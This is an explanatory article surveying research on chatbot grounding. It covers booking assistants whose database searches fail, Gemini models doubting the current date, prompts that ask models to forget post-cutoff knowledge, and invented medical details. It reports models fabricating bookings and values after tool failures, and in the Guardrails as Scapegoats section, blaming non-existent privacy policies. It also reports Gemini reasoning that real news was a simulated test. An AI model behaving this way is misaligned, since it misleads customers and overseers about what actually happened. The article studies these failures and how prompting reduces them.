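*Task Matters* ran into the same difficulty with free-text answers. The passage about toothache said people could treat it at home, and the tested model repeated this, along with the sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions told it not to check facts. On 50 examples, its agreement with human scorers had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The researchers therefore switched to multiple choice, so their 31-point gap, unlike the 0.049, doesn't depend on a judge.

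### Copying and reasoning

The results line up fairly well if they are sorted by how much the model had to do with the text.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | What it knew beforehand | Effect of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeripity Venkata | Repeat an answer stated in one sentence | 40% to 62% of the answers | None |
| Kochelka and colleagues | Turn data into a sentence | Often little or nothing | 0.049 on a 5-point scale |
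| *Task Matters*, extraction | Copy a sentence from a passage | A consistent answer to every question | None, or a slight gain |
| *Task Matters*, passage only | Read a passage and choose one of four answers | A consistent answer to every question | About 31 points for GPT-5.2 with implausible passages |

The third column complicates this explanation. The models in the first two experiments had less knowledge, which could account for their sticking to the text just as well as the easy task could. The two rows from *Task Matters* help separate these possibilities because they use the same passages and beliefs. Models with a settled answer from pre-training still copied the contradicting sentence without trouble, and did worse only when they had to choose an answer. The type of task therefore probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

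The reasoning doesn't explain everything, since Llama 4 Scout changed the date of a battle while doing little more than copying. Multiple choice also lists the memorised answer as an option, which the other experiments didn't do, and that may have a larger effect than the reasoning. Plausibility matters too, as models mostly followed the plausible full-length documents that Luo and colleagues wrote, even when the models had memorised the answer.

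The passage-only task may also not involve much reasoning, since the Kodimunai question takes very little. A better test would state the same fact in two ways. One prompt might say that the Linden closes at eight, and another that it closes two hours after the library, which shuts at six. If reasoning makes models more likely to draw on memory, they should answer "six" more often with the second prompt. None of these experiments made that comparison. In the meantime, the owner can avoid the issue by writing out the closing time for each day, including holidays, so that the chatbot only has to copy it.

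## A booking assistant whose database fails

A chatbot can only copy a fact that is in its prompt. A booking assistant gets its facts from a database during the conversation. If the search fails, its prompt contains an error message or an empty list instead of an answer. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested what six small models tell the customer when this happens. Without special instructions, the models often invented a result. A general warning not to hallucinate reduced these inventions by about a third. A procedure with a step for each kind of failure reduced them by 50% on one set of conversations and 42% on another.

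### From request to reply

Researchers call this kind of conversation task-oriented dialogue, because the customer wants to get something done. *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023) describes hallucination, such as offering places that aren't in the database, as perhaps the most important error of the models it tested.

Suppose the Linden's owner connects the chatbot to a booking system, and a customer asks for a table for four at one o'clock on Saturday.

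1. The model works out the details of the request.
2. A program searches the database for a free table.
3. The program puts the result in the model's prompt.
4. The model writes a reply.

If the second step fails, the model still has to write something in the fourth. It has probably seen many booking confirmations in training, so it can easily produce a convincing one.

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues took the customer's first message from conversations in two public collections. MultiWOZ covers hotels, restaurants, taxis, trains and attractions, while SGD covers 20 kinds of service, including flights and events. For each collection, they used 100 conversations in which the search succeeded and 100 for each of three injected faults:

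| Fault | What the database returns | Desired reply |
|---|---|---|
| Empty result | No matches | Say so, and offer to loosen the requirements |
| Wrong domain | Results for a different service, such as hotels instead of restaurants | Point out the mismatch and check with the customer |
| API error (a failed connection between programs) | A timeout or server error | Apologise and ask the customer to try again |

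### Three system prompts

The simplest prompt gave the model the database's response with no special instruction. The second told the model not to hallucinate and to acknowledge failures honestly. The third, called Guided-Retry, told the model to read a status field in the database's response and follow the instructions for that status. For a wrong-domain result, the model was told to "state the result appears to be from the wrong domain" and ask the customer to confirm. The prompt also included the instruction "NEVER fabricate a booking reference, venue name, or confirmation detail."

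The replies below are invented illustrations, not quotations from the experiment. In each case, the Linden's booking system has timed out.

| Prompt | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|
| No instruction | "I've booked your table for four at one o'clock on Saturday. Your reference is LN4471." |
| General warning | "I'm sorry, I couldn't find that information. Can I help with anything else?" |
| Guided-Retry | "I'm sorry, our booking system isn't responding, so you don't have a table yet. Please try again in a few minutes." |

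The second reply is honest, but it leaves the customer unsure whether the café is full.

### More honest, and sometimes more useful

These are the averages for the six models, in per cent. "Appropriate action" means the reply did what the situation called for, such as asking the customer to try again.

| Prompt | Hallucination, MultiWOZ | Hallucination, SGD | Appropriate action, MultiWOZ | Appropriate action, SGD |
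|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30.5 | 20.9 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| General warning | 20.6 | 14.0 | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Guided-Retry | 15.3 | 12.2 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The paper describes the hallucination rates as shares of the failed searches, but they seem to be shares of all searches, including the successful ones, which produced no hallucinations. With no instruction, the rates for the three faults on MultiWOZ average 40.6%, and three quarters of that is 30.5%. On MultiWOZ, the rate among failed searches fell from 40.6% with no instruction to 27.7% with the warning and 20.4% with Guided-Retry. On SGD, it fell from 27.7% to 18.7% and 16.3%. The relative improvement is the same, but even with the best prompt the models invented something in about one in five or six failed searches.

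The general warning achieved roughly two thirds of Guided-Retry's reduction in hallucination on MultiWOZ and nearly four fifths on SGD. But it raised the rate of appropriate next actions by only 4 or 5 points, compared with 17 and 25 for Guided-Retry.

That second comparison favours Guided-Retry, because the prompt spells out the actions that the scoring rewards. This doesn't matter to a developer who already knows what the chatbot should say. But the result mostly shows that the models can follow a procedure, and gives little evidence of whether they could work out a sensible response themselves.

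### Phi-3 and the other models

The hallucination rates for each model, again including successful searches, were:

| Model | MultiWOZ: none | MultiWOZ: warning | MultiWOZ: Guided-Retry | SGD: none | SGD: warning | SGD: Guided-Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8 | 21.0 | 5.8 | 33.2 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
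| Mistral | 30.8 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Phi-3 | 44.5 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 14.5 | 6.8 |

With Guided-Retry, DeepSeek-R1 improved the most and had the lowest hallucination rates, while Phi-3, a Microsoft model, had the highest. Phi-3 hallucinated more with Guided-Retry than with the general warning, and on SGD it hallucinated more than with no instruction. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues conclude that Phi-3 doesn't reliably follow structured instructions, but it must have followed some of them, since its rate of appropriate action on SGD rose from 62.3% to 76.2%.

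A reply can be an appropriate response to the database error and still contain a hallucination. With Guided-Retry on MultiWOZ, Llama-3 scored 99.8% for appropriate action and 16.2% for hallucination. Out of 400 replies, 399 were counted as appropriate and 65 as containing a hallucination, so at least 64 were counted as both. Such a reply might apologise for the error and then recommend a restaurant that doesn't exist. Some of the counted hallucinations could be false alarms, because the scoring program only looked for words and patterns that suggest one.

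The paper reports that every model's change from no instruction to Guided-Retry was statistically significant, with p below 0.001. That can't be true of Gemma-2's hallucination rate on SGD, which fell by six replies out of 400. Even if six replies improved and none got worse, the test the researchers used would give a p-value of 0.03. The large drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral are much more convincing.

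### Empty, mismatched and broken results

The type of fault also mattered. These averages, in per cent, cover only the failed searches.

| Fault | MultiWOZ: none | MultiWOZ: warning | MultiWOZ: Guided-Retry | SGD: none | SGD: warning | SGD: Guided-Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 34.3 | 28 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 13 | 18.0 |
| Wrong domain | 47.8 | 30 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 23 | 17.0 |
| API error | 39.7 | 25 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 20 | 14.0 |

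Without instructions, wrong-domain results caused the most hallucination. The researchers suggest that models often reuse words from the irrelevant result without detecting the mismatch. They also call wrong-domain results the hardest fault under Guided-Retry, but in their figures for that condition, empty results caused slightly more hallucination on SGD and clearly more on MultiWOZ.

For empty results on SGD, the general warning did better than the procedure (13% against 18%). One possible reason is that under Guided-Retry the model has to admit failure and also suggest loosening the requirements, and it may then name a restaurant that would fit the looser ones. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

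An empty result is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the Linden has no free tables or that the search failed. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues treat it as a search that found no match, so they count a reply that reports no match as correct. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) treats empty results as silent system failures. It counts a reply such as "there is no profile data available" as fabrication, because the reply implies that the search worked and found nothing. By this stricter standard, GPT-4o fabricated in 55% of its replies to empty, incomplete or garbled data. If the database returns the same empty list in both cases, the model can't tell which interpretation is right, however the prompt is worded.

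### Why a procedure might beat a prohibition

The instruction "Do not hallucinate" rules out some replies but doesn't tell the model what to write instead. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends telling the model to use only the provided sources and specifying what it should say if the evidence is missing. Models may also be worse at following prohibitions than positive instructions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes following negative instructions as a separate, rarely studied ability, and finds that models may comply only partly even when they evidently understand the instruction.

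A procedure also requires less judgment than a warning. To follow Guided-Retry, a model only has to match a status to an instruction. That may be easier for a small model than recognising that the booking reference it is about to write has no source, which it must do to obey the warning.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Guided-Retry combines the procedure with a ban of its own, and the general warning also includes a positive instruction to acknowledge failures.

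Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared several instructions more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as a bank balance, but the tool it called never returned a usable value. On 688 questions, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, meaning they gave an unsupported value or a false reason for withholding it. Adding an instruction to check the data lowered this to 6.5%. The most effective added instruction, which required the model to begin with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", lowered it to 0.9%.

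Sethi and colleagues conclude that naming failure as a permitted outcome helps. The Guided-Retry results fit that conclusion, but the best instruction also listed examples of unusable data, such as empty results and unreadable text, and this list may partly explain the results. A more serious problem is that all the data in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The Linden's owner would also need to know how often the chatbot turns customers away when a table is free.

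### Failures that look like success

Guided-Retry depends on the status field being right. When a result comes from the wrong domain, the field already identifies the mismatch, so the model doesn't have to spot it. A real database that returned hotels instead of restaurants might well report a successful search, and the model would then follow the wrong branch of the procedure.

Other experiments suggest this matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies under Sethi and colleagues' standard prompt when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its replies were dishonest.

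Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar limit to general warnings. They gave four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, file-reading and database-query tasks and made the tools fail. Telling the models to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It helped most when the tool clearly refused access, cutting fabrication from 15% to 6%. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate went from 38% to 40%.

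In one case, a model received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication because the answer is false about the world. An instruction to stick to the supplied data can't prevent that error, because the model had already done so and added the rows correctly.

General instructions can also have side effects. When Singh told models to prioritise privacy and data security, the number of replies that blamed a non-existent policy or restriction rose from one (0.25%) to 15 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. A hospital patient who asked about allergies might hear that privacy rules prevented an answer, and the staff might never learn that the database was broken.

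If the status field identifies the fault, the developer may not need a model to write the reply. A program could read "API error" and send a fixed apology, with no chance of inventing a booking. A prompt is more useful for faults that software can't recognise, such as a result that looks normal but answers a different question. The Guided-Retry experiment provides little evidence about such faults.

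### What people found in the replies

Nine people read 60 of the replies to failed searches without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They looked for false commitments, where the model claimed a booking, confirmation or specific database result that it didn't have. Most readers found a false commitment in 4 of the 21 replies with no instruction, 2 of the 19 with the general warning and none of the 20 with Guided-Retry. The readers agreed well (a kappa of 0.77). The order of the prompts supports the main result, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

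Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues say that this check supports their automatic measure of false commitments. The ranking is similar, but the automatic measure found false commitments in at most 1.2% of any model's replies, while the readers found them in 10% of their sample. The automatic measure therefore probably missed most of them.

The readers also did not check the hallucination rate directly. At the rate the automatic detector measured for Guided-Retry, three or four of its 20 replies should have contained a hallucination, but the readers found no false commitments. The detector may count milder inventions, such as suggesting a place without claiming to have booked it, or it may raise false alarms. Either way, the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall ranking.

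The six models have only 7 to 9 billion weights each, and current commercial models would probably do better when the database clearly reports an error. The experimenters also created the faults artificially, in equal numbers of each type, whereas a real booking system might time out often and almost never return the wrong service.

Each test also stopped after one reply. A real customer might answer the apology with "OK, try again", or ask whether the table is still free. Jeripity Venkata's results on earlier answers suggest that if the Linden's chatbot has already invented a booking reference, it may continue to confirm the booking even after the database recovers and shows that the table was never reserved.

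## Telling a model what date it is

When a customer asks the Linden's chatbot for a table "this Saturday", the chatbot needs to know today's date. A language model has no clock, so the date has to come from the prompt or a search. If the model relies on its memory instead, it will tend to get the date wrong, because people go on using a model for months or years after its training data ends. Google's Gemini 3 became known for rejecting the date it received, although it usually gave acceptable answers anyway. Researchers have also tried telling a model to answer as if its knowledge ended in some earlier year. This works fairly well when the question asks directly about something that changed after that year, but much less well when the answer only depends on the change indirectly.

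### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it a day early, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", according to the account quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. He showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, and it replied that they were AI-generated and listed the supposed giveaways. He then noticed that Google Search was off. With search on, the model looked up the date, accepted it and apologised.

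This is odd, because Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, such as one naming the wrong film director. One guess is that a different director changes a single fact, while a different year conflicts with much of what the model learned about the present, including who holds office and which products exist. Another is that a real news report from 2025 may resemble a forecast, a plan or fiction, the only kinds of text about years after the cutoff that the training data can contain.

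A model could still doubt the date even when it had search results. In February 2026, a user published parts of the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the 2026 news reports as possible satire or an alternate reality. On another question, its reasoning concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated. It took the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test, then planned to answer as if the material were real.

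Those answers were grounded, since they used the supplied text, and the main problem was wasted reasoning. But reports on Google's developer forum describe cases where the disbelief affected the answer. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul showed a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026, and the model assumed the log had a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool when the model offered to add references about a war. None of the links worked, and its explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future.

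*gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints* reports the clearest failure of grounding. It describes using the model to tidy transcripts by removing filler words and fixing punctuation. When a speaker said "Sonnet 5", the name of a Claude model, the tidied text read "Sonnet 3.5". Three system prompts were tried, one of which used capital letters to forbid such changes, and the model complied about one time in three. Llama 4 Scout made the same kind of error when it changed the false date of a battle to the real one, but Gemini's change introduced a mistake into text that had been correct.

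These reports can't show how common the problem was, because people rarely post about a model that accepts the date. They suggest it started before Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on Google's consumer website but gave a date in May 2024 in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Another user explained that the consumer site gives the model tools, such as search, that can retrieve the date. So even if the consumer site gives the Linden's owner the right date, a chatbot built on the same model may not.

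### Swapping the training responses

Experiments at Google's AI lab suggest that an early knowledge cutoff isn't enough to make a model doubt the date, but it may contribute, since a longer gap between cutoff and release means more unfamiliar news. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as released in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, a gap of 16 months. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was under five months.

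The experiments concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stage after pre-training in which developers train a model to imitate sample responses to prompts. Another model, called the teacher, often writes those responses. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and SFT. The finished and earlier versions behaved very similarly on safety tests, which suggested that most safety-related behaviour comes from those two stages.

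For the follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind researchers wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026. An LLM judge marked a reply for "date confusion" if the answer or the reasoning before it expressed any doubt that the year was 2026, even if the summary was perfect.

The researchers took the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the responses. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't doubt the date. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's own data, where two other open models had written them. All these versions had the same pre-training and cutoff, so the difference must come from the responses.

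The researchers next identified the 734 prompts, out of 10,000, for which Gemini's or Olmo's response included a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Does the trained model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
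| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |

Replacing about 7% of the responses removed the behaviour, while deleting the same 7% barely changed it. This is probably because replacement takes away Gemini's responses about dates and also adds 734 examples of a model handling dates normally. After deletion, the trained model has no examples of what to do with a date, so it has to generalize from more than 9,000 other Gemini responses.

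Google DeepMind isn't sure why those other responses lead back to date confusion. The responses may contain milder forms of the behaviour that the filter missed. Or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it should be, one that would also doubt the date. The paper calls the date-related responses both "sufficient and necessary", but the last row of the table shows that the behaviour can persist without them. Replacing them with good examples removed it.

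A general suspicion of being tested doesn't seem to cause the date confusion. The researchers ran the same comparison on 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned possibly being in a simulation, and date confusion changed no more than they expected from swapping that many responses. However, an LLM judge picked out those prompts and may have flagged too many, since they make up almost a quarter of an ordinary training set.

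The team describes this as informal research, and it fine-tuned only one Gemini model this way. Other developers' models can have the problem too. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 and found that their responses cast doubt on the date, but not much more than those of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. There seems to be no published test of whether Gemini 4 still has the problem. Google now knows of a remedy, but the Linden's owner can't see which responses went into a model's training, and would have to check by giving the chatbot a few documents with recent dates.

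### Google's advice on strict grounding

Google Cloud's prompting guide for Gemini 3 says the model may fall back on its training when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. The guide recommends declaring the supplied text the only source of truth for the session. Its sample instruction goes much further, forbidding the model to use its own knowledge or even common sense. It also includes "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts", and tells the model to answer that the information isn't available unless the exact answer is in the text.

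The same guide warns against telling Gemini 3 "do not infer". The model may apply the instruction too broadly and fail at simple arithmetic, basic logic or combining facts from different parts of a document. Google's example of a bad prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If the document gives only income and costs, the model has to subtract to answer. The better version tells the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the supplied text, and not to use outside information.

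The two pieces of advice conflict, and the choice between them matters even for a café. Suppose the Linden's prompt says that today is Sunday, that the time is half past four and that the café closes at five on Sundays. A customer asks, "How long have I got?" The answer is half an hour, which the prompt doesn't state. The chatbot should reply that it has no such information if it follows the strict sample, but it can do the subtraction if it follows the better version of the profit prompt.

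A shorter example in Google's *Prompt design strategies* shows how hard it would be to ban inference altogether. The prompt contains a router troubleshooting guide and the instruction "Respond with only the text provided." The customer describes a yellow light that is "blinking slowly", while the guide has an entry for "slowly pulsing yellow". The sample answer uses the right entry, which requires inferring that both phrases describe the same light.

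Another problem with the strict sample is that it tells the model to treat any fact missing from the supplied text as "completely untruthful" as well as unsupported. If the Linden's prompt doesn't mention parking, a model that took this literally could tell customers that there is none, which would be a hallucination caused by the instruction. The model should say "I don't have information about parking" instead.

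Google gives no test results for any of these wordings. The strict sample suits a task such as copying figures from an invoice, which requires no inference. In a customer-service chatbot, the ban on outside information helps, but the ban on inference does more harm than good. The guide also recommends putting prohibitions at the end of a long prompt, because Gemini 3 may drop them if they come too early.

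### A notice about news after the cutoff

At least one of Anthropic's published system prompts describes events from after the model's cutoff. In June 2026, the company suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with US export controls. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the notice about this in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. The notice dates the suspension to June 12, the lifting of the controls to June 30, and the return of access to July 1. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026, before these events.

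Anthropic's published prompt also explains that the news will be unfamiliar because the events came after the training data ended, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice". It tells the model to confirm the events plainly if someone asks, and to look for newer information if it can search. The explanation addresses the error in Gemini's reasoning, which took unfamiliar news as evidence of a trick, by giving the model a more ordinary reason why it has no memory of an event.

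According to another line, an earlier message that gives a different model name or knowledge cutoff may still be accurate, because the user may have switched models during the conversation. Without that line, a model could mistake an older model's cutoff for its own, since both models' replies appear in the transcript under the same label.

Anthropic hasn't published a test of what these lines achieve, so they are an example of good practice and not evidence that it works. They also cover only the company's consumer apps. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes the current and past prompts for these apps, but not the ones for its coding tool, Claude Code. A business with its own chatbot has to write its own notice. The Linden's could read: "Today is Sunday, 29 November 2026. This is later than your training data, so some of the facts below may be new to you. The café now closes at eight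 from Monday to Saturday and at five on Sunday." To test whether the middle sentence helps, the café could simply remove it.

### Pretending that it is an earlier year

Some researchers want a model to ignore recent knowledge. For example, if they test a model's forecasting by asking it to predict share prices for 2010 to 2015, it could score well from memory, because it may have read those prices in training. Retraining it on older text would be expensive, so Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether an instruction could make a model ignore what it had learned about later years. They told models that their memory ended on December 31 of some earlier year, and that they must assume they had never learned anything from after that date, even if it seemed obvious.

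They wrote three kinds of question:

| Kind | Example | Answer from full memory | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (675 questions) | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| Semantic (303) | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | A video platform | The sound of a clock |
| Counterfactual (689) | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics held, with a cutoff in 2018? | 2021 | 2020 |

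The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics by a year. A model whose training data really ended in 2018 would have no information about the pandemic, so it would predict that the Games would take place on schedule.

Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. On the factual and counterfactual questions, the models chose between two answers, and the researchers counted the instruction as working if it made a model switch from one to the other.

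The 70% for word meanings is less impressive than it looks. To score a definition, a program turned it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared it with the old and new meanings of the word:

r = similarity to old meaning ÷ (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning).

The researchers counted a success whenever the instruction raised r, even slightly. An instruction that only changed the wording of the model's definition at random would raise r about half the time.

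Models that reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. These are the success rates with one of the two instructions, in per cent.

| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6 | 57.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 74.6 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9 | 56.8 | 47.8 |

### Recalling the cutoff before answering

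The 2025 instruction was to reply with only an answer, such as a single letter. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) let models write one or two short sentences first. Their "self-recall" prompt has the model state its cutoff, as in "My knowledge is restricted to events and information available up to December 31, 2020." Their "question-recall" prompt has it give a brief overview of relevant facts and their years. They also tried combining the two, as well as two common prompts for eliciting a plan or step-by-step reasoning.

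The table gives the share of counterfactual questions on which each model picked the desired answer from four options, in per cent.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
| With a plan | 36.4 | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| With self-recall | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| With question-recall | 43.6 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
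| With self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Using both sentences raised the success rate by 9 to 20 points. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On factual questions, the combination raised Llama's score by 12 points and GPT-4o's by 10, but lowered the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 2. On word meanings, it added at most 4 points. Self-recall alone, which adds only one sentence to the prompt, improved every model on all three kinds of question, though some gains were slight.

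These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. The same instruction made GPT-4o abandon its usual answer on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in the older experiment and 56.7% in the newer one. Asai and colleagues offered four options instead of two and dropped any question that one of their models couldn't answer without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

Some of the questions are also flawed. One asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, the original host, which dropped out and was replaced by Equatorial Guinea. But the cutoff for this question is 2010, and African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011. A model that had lost its knowledge of events after 2010 could only guess, so one that answers Morocco may be using facts it was supposed to ignore.

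A second test used 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century, all of which Llama 3.3 could date correctly. The researchers set a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. The basic instruction produced the desired "no" 72.0% of the time, and adding the two recall sentences raised this to 89.5%. With the basic instruction, the model answered "no" slightly more often for events nine years after the cutoff (74.9%) than for events in the cutoff year itself (67.3%). The test should also have included some events from before the cutoff, because a model that answered "no" to every question would have scored 100%.

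### Facts and their consequences

When a question asks directly about something that changed, the model only has to notice that the change came after the cutoff. The question about the president works this way. The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic, and "2021" is simply the answer the model remembers. To get from there to 2020, the model has to

1. recall why the Games took place in 2021,
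2. notice that the cause came after the cutoff, and
3. work out what people would have expected without it.

A model that must reply with one letter can't write any of this out. That fits the good results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which reason before they answer, but it doesn't explain why asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its success rate in half. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up the facts the model should ignore. In one of their examples, the question is whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, and the cutoff is the end of 2020. The model wrote that the country's parliament voted for this on June 9, 2021, then that it had no information about events after 2020, and gave the desired answer, "no".

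Reasoning may therefore help only if the model keeps checking each step against the cutoff. The training that teaches models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length may also teach them to make these checks, and GPT-4o has no comparable training. The results for gpt-oss-120b, also a reasoning model, fit this idea because the step-by-step prompt hardly affected it. The self-recall sentence may work for a similar reason, since it puts the cutoff into the model's own reply just before the answer. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, a claim in the model's own turn also influenced some models more than the same claim from a user.

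These prompts change which answer the model gives without removing its knowledge, and Asai and colleagues warn that such prompts can't guarantee true forgetting. A success rate of 70% on questions like the Olympics one would be far too low for a test of forecasting, because the model could answer the other 30% from memory and look like a good forecaster.

The Linden's owner has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the old directory gave the closing time as six and last food orders as half past five. The owner tells the chatbot that the café now closes at eight, but doesn't mention food. The new closing time directly contradicts the old one, but only implies that the time for last food orders has changed. If a customer asks about food, the chatbot might well answer "half past five", even if it gives the closing time correctly. When a fact changes, the owner should also write out whatever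 else changes with it.

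## When the prompt itself contains a false detail

Customers, patients and staff write part of the text a business's chatbot receives, and they make mistakes. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave models patient cases that each contained an invented disease, symptom or test. The models usually treated the invention as real. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. This caution is nearly the opposite of a grounding instruction, because the model has to check the prompt against its pre-training knowledge instead of setting that knowledge aside.

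### Three hundred cases, each with one invention

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published the experiment in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They gave six models 300 short cases, each designed by physicians to contain one false detail (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025). The models first received the cases with no guidance. In a second round, the researchers added the caution (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

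Here is a made-up example of such a case. A 58-year-old woman feels tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs, and it goes away when she rests. Her blood pressure is normal and her Pellworth test is positive. What should her doctor do next? There is no such thing as a Pellworth test, and a model might reply in at least three ways:

| Reply | Verdict under the study's definition |
|---|---|
| "A positive Pellworth test indicates inflammation around the heart. Start anti-inflammatory treatment." | Hallucination |
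| "I don't recognise the Pellworth test, so please check the name. Chest tightness on exertion calls for an ECG." | No hallucination |
| "Chest tightness on exertion calls for an ECG." | No hallucination |

The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or didn't mention the detail. Passing replies that don't mention the detail is generous, because false details can come from typing errors or misheard symptoms, as Medical Economics points out. If "Pellworth" is a garbled name for a real test, the third reply ignores a real result without telling the doctor.

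"Hallucination" here means a claim that is false about the world. Grounding only requires that the prompt support a claim, so a reply that just repeats the positive Pellworth test from the case notes is acceptable by that standard. The claim about inflammation is a hallucination by both standards, because it's false and the notes don't contain it.

### What the caution achieved

These are the hallucination rates, in per cent. The last row follows from the first two if each model counted equally towards the average.

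| Models | No caution | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| Average of all six | 66 | 44 |
| Average of the other five | About 69 | About 48 |

GPT-4o did best. A distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) did worst, hallucinating in more than 80% of cases without the caution. Medical Economics also gives 50% as the lowest rate for any model, which conflicts with GPT-4o being the best at 53%.

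The caution cut GPT-4o's error rate by more than half and the average rate by a third, though Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said it cut errors "nearly in half". Even with the caution, GPT-4o accepted the invented detail in about 69 of the 300 cases. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted everything would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how often the caution would lead a model to question a real disease.

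Changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had no significant effect. This makes sense if the most likely continuation already treats the Pellworth test as real, because lowering the temperature would only make the model produce that continuation more consistently.

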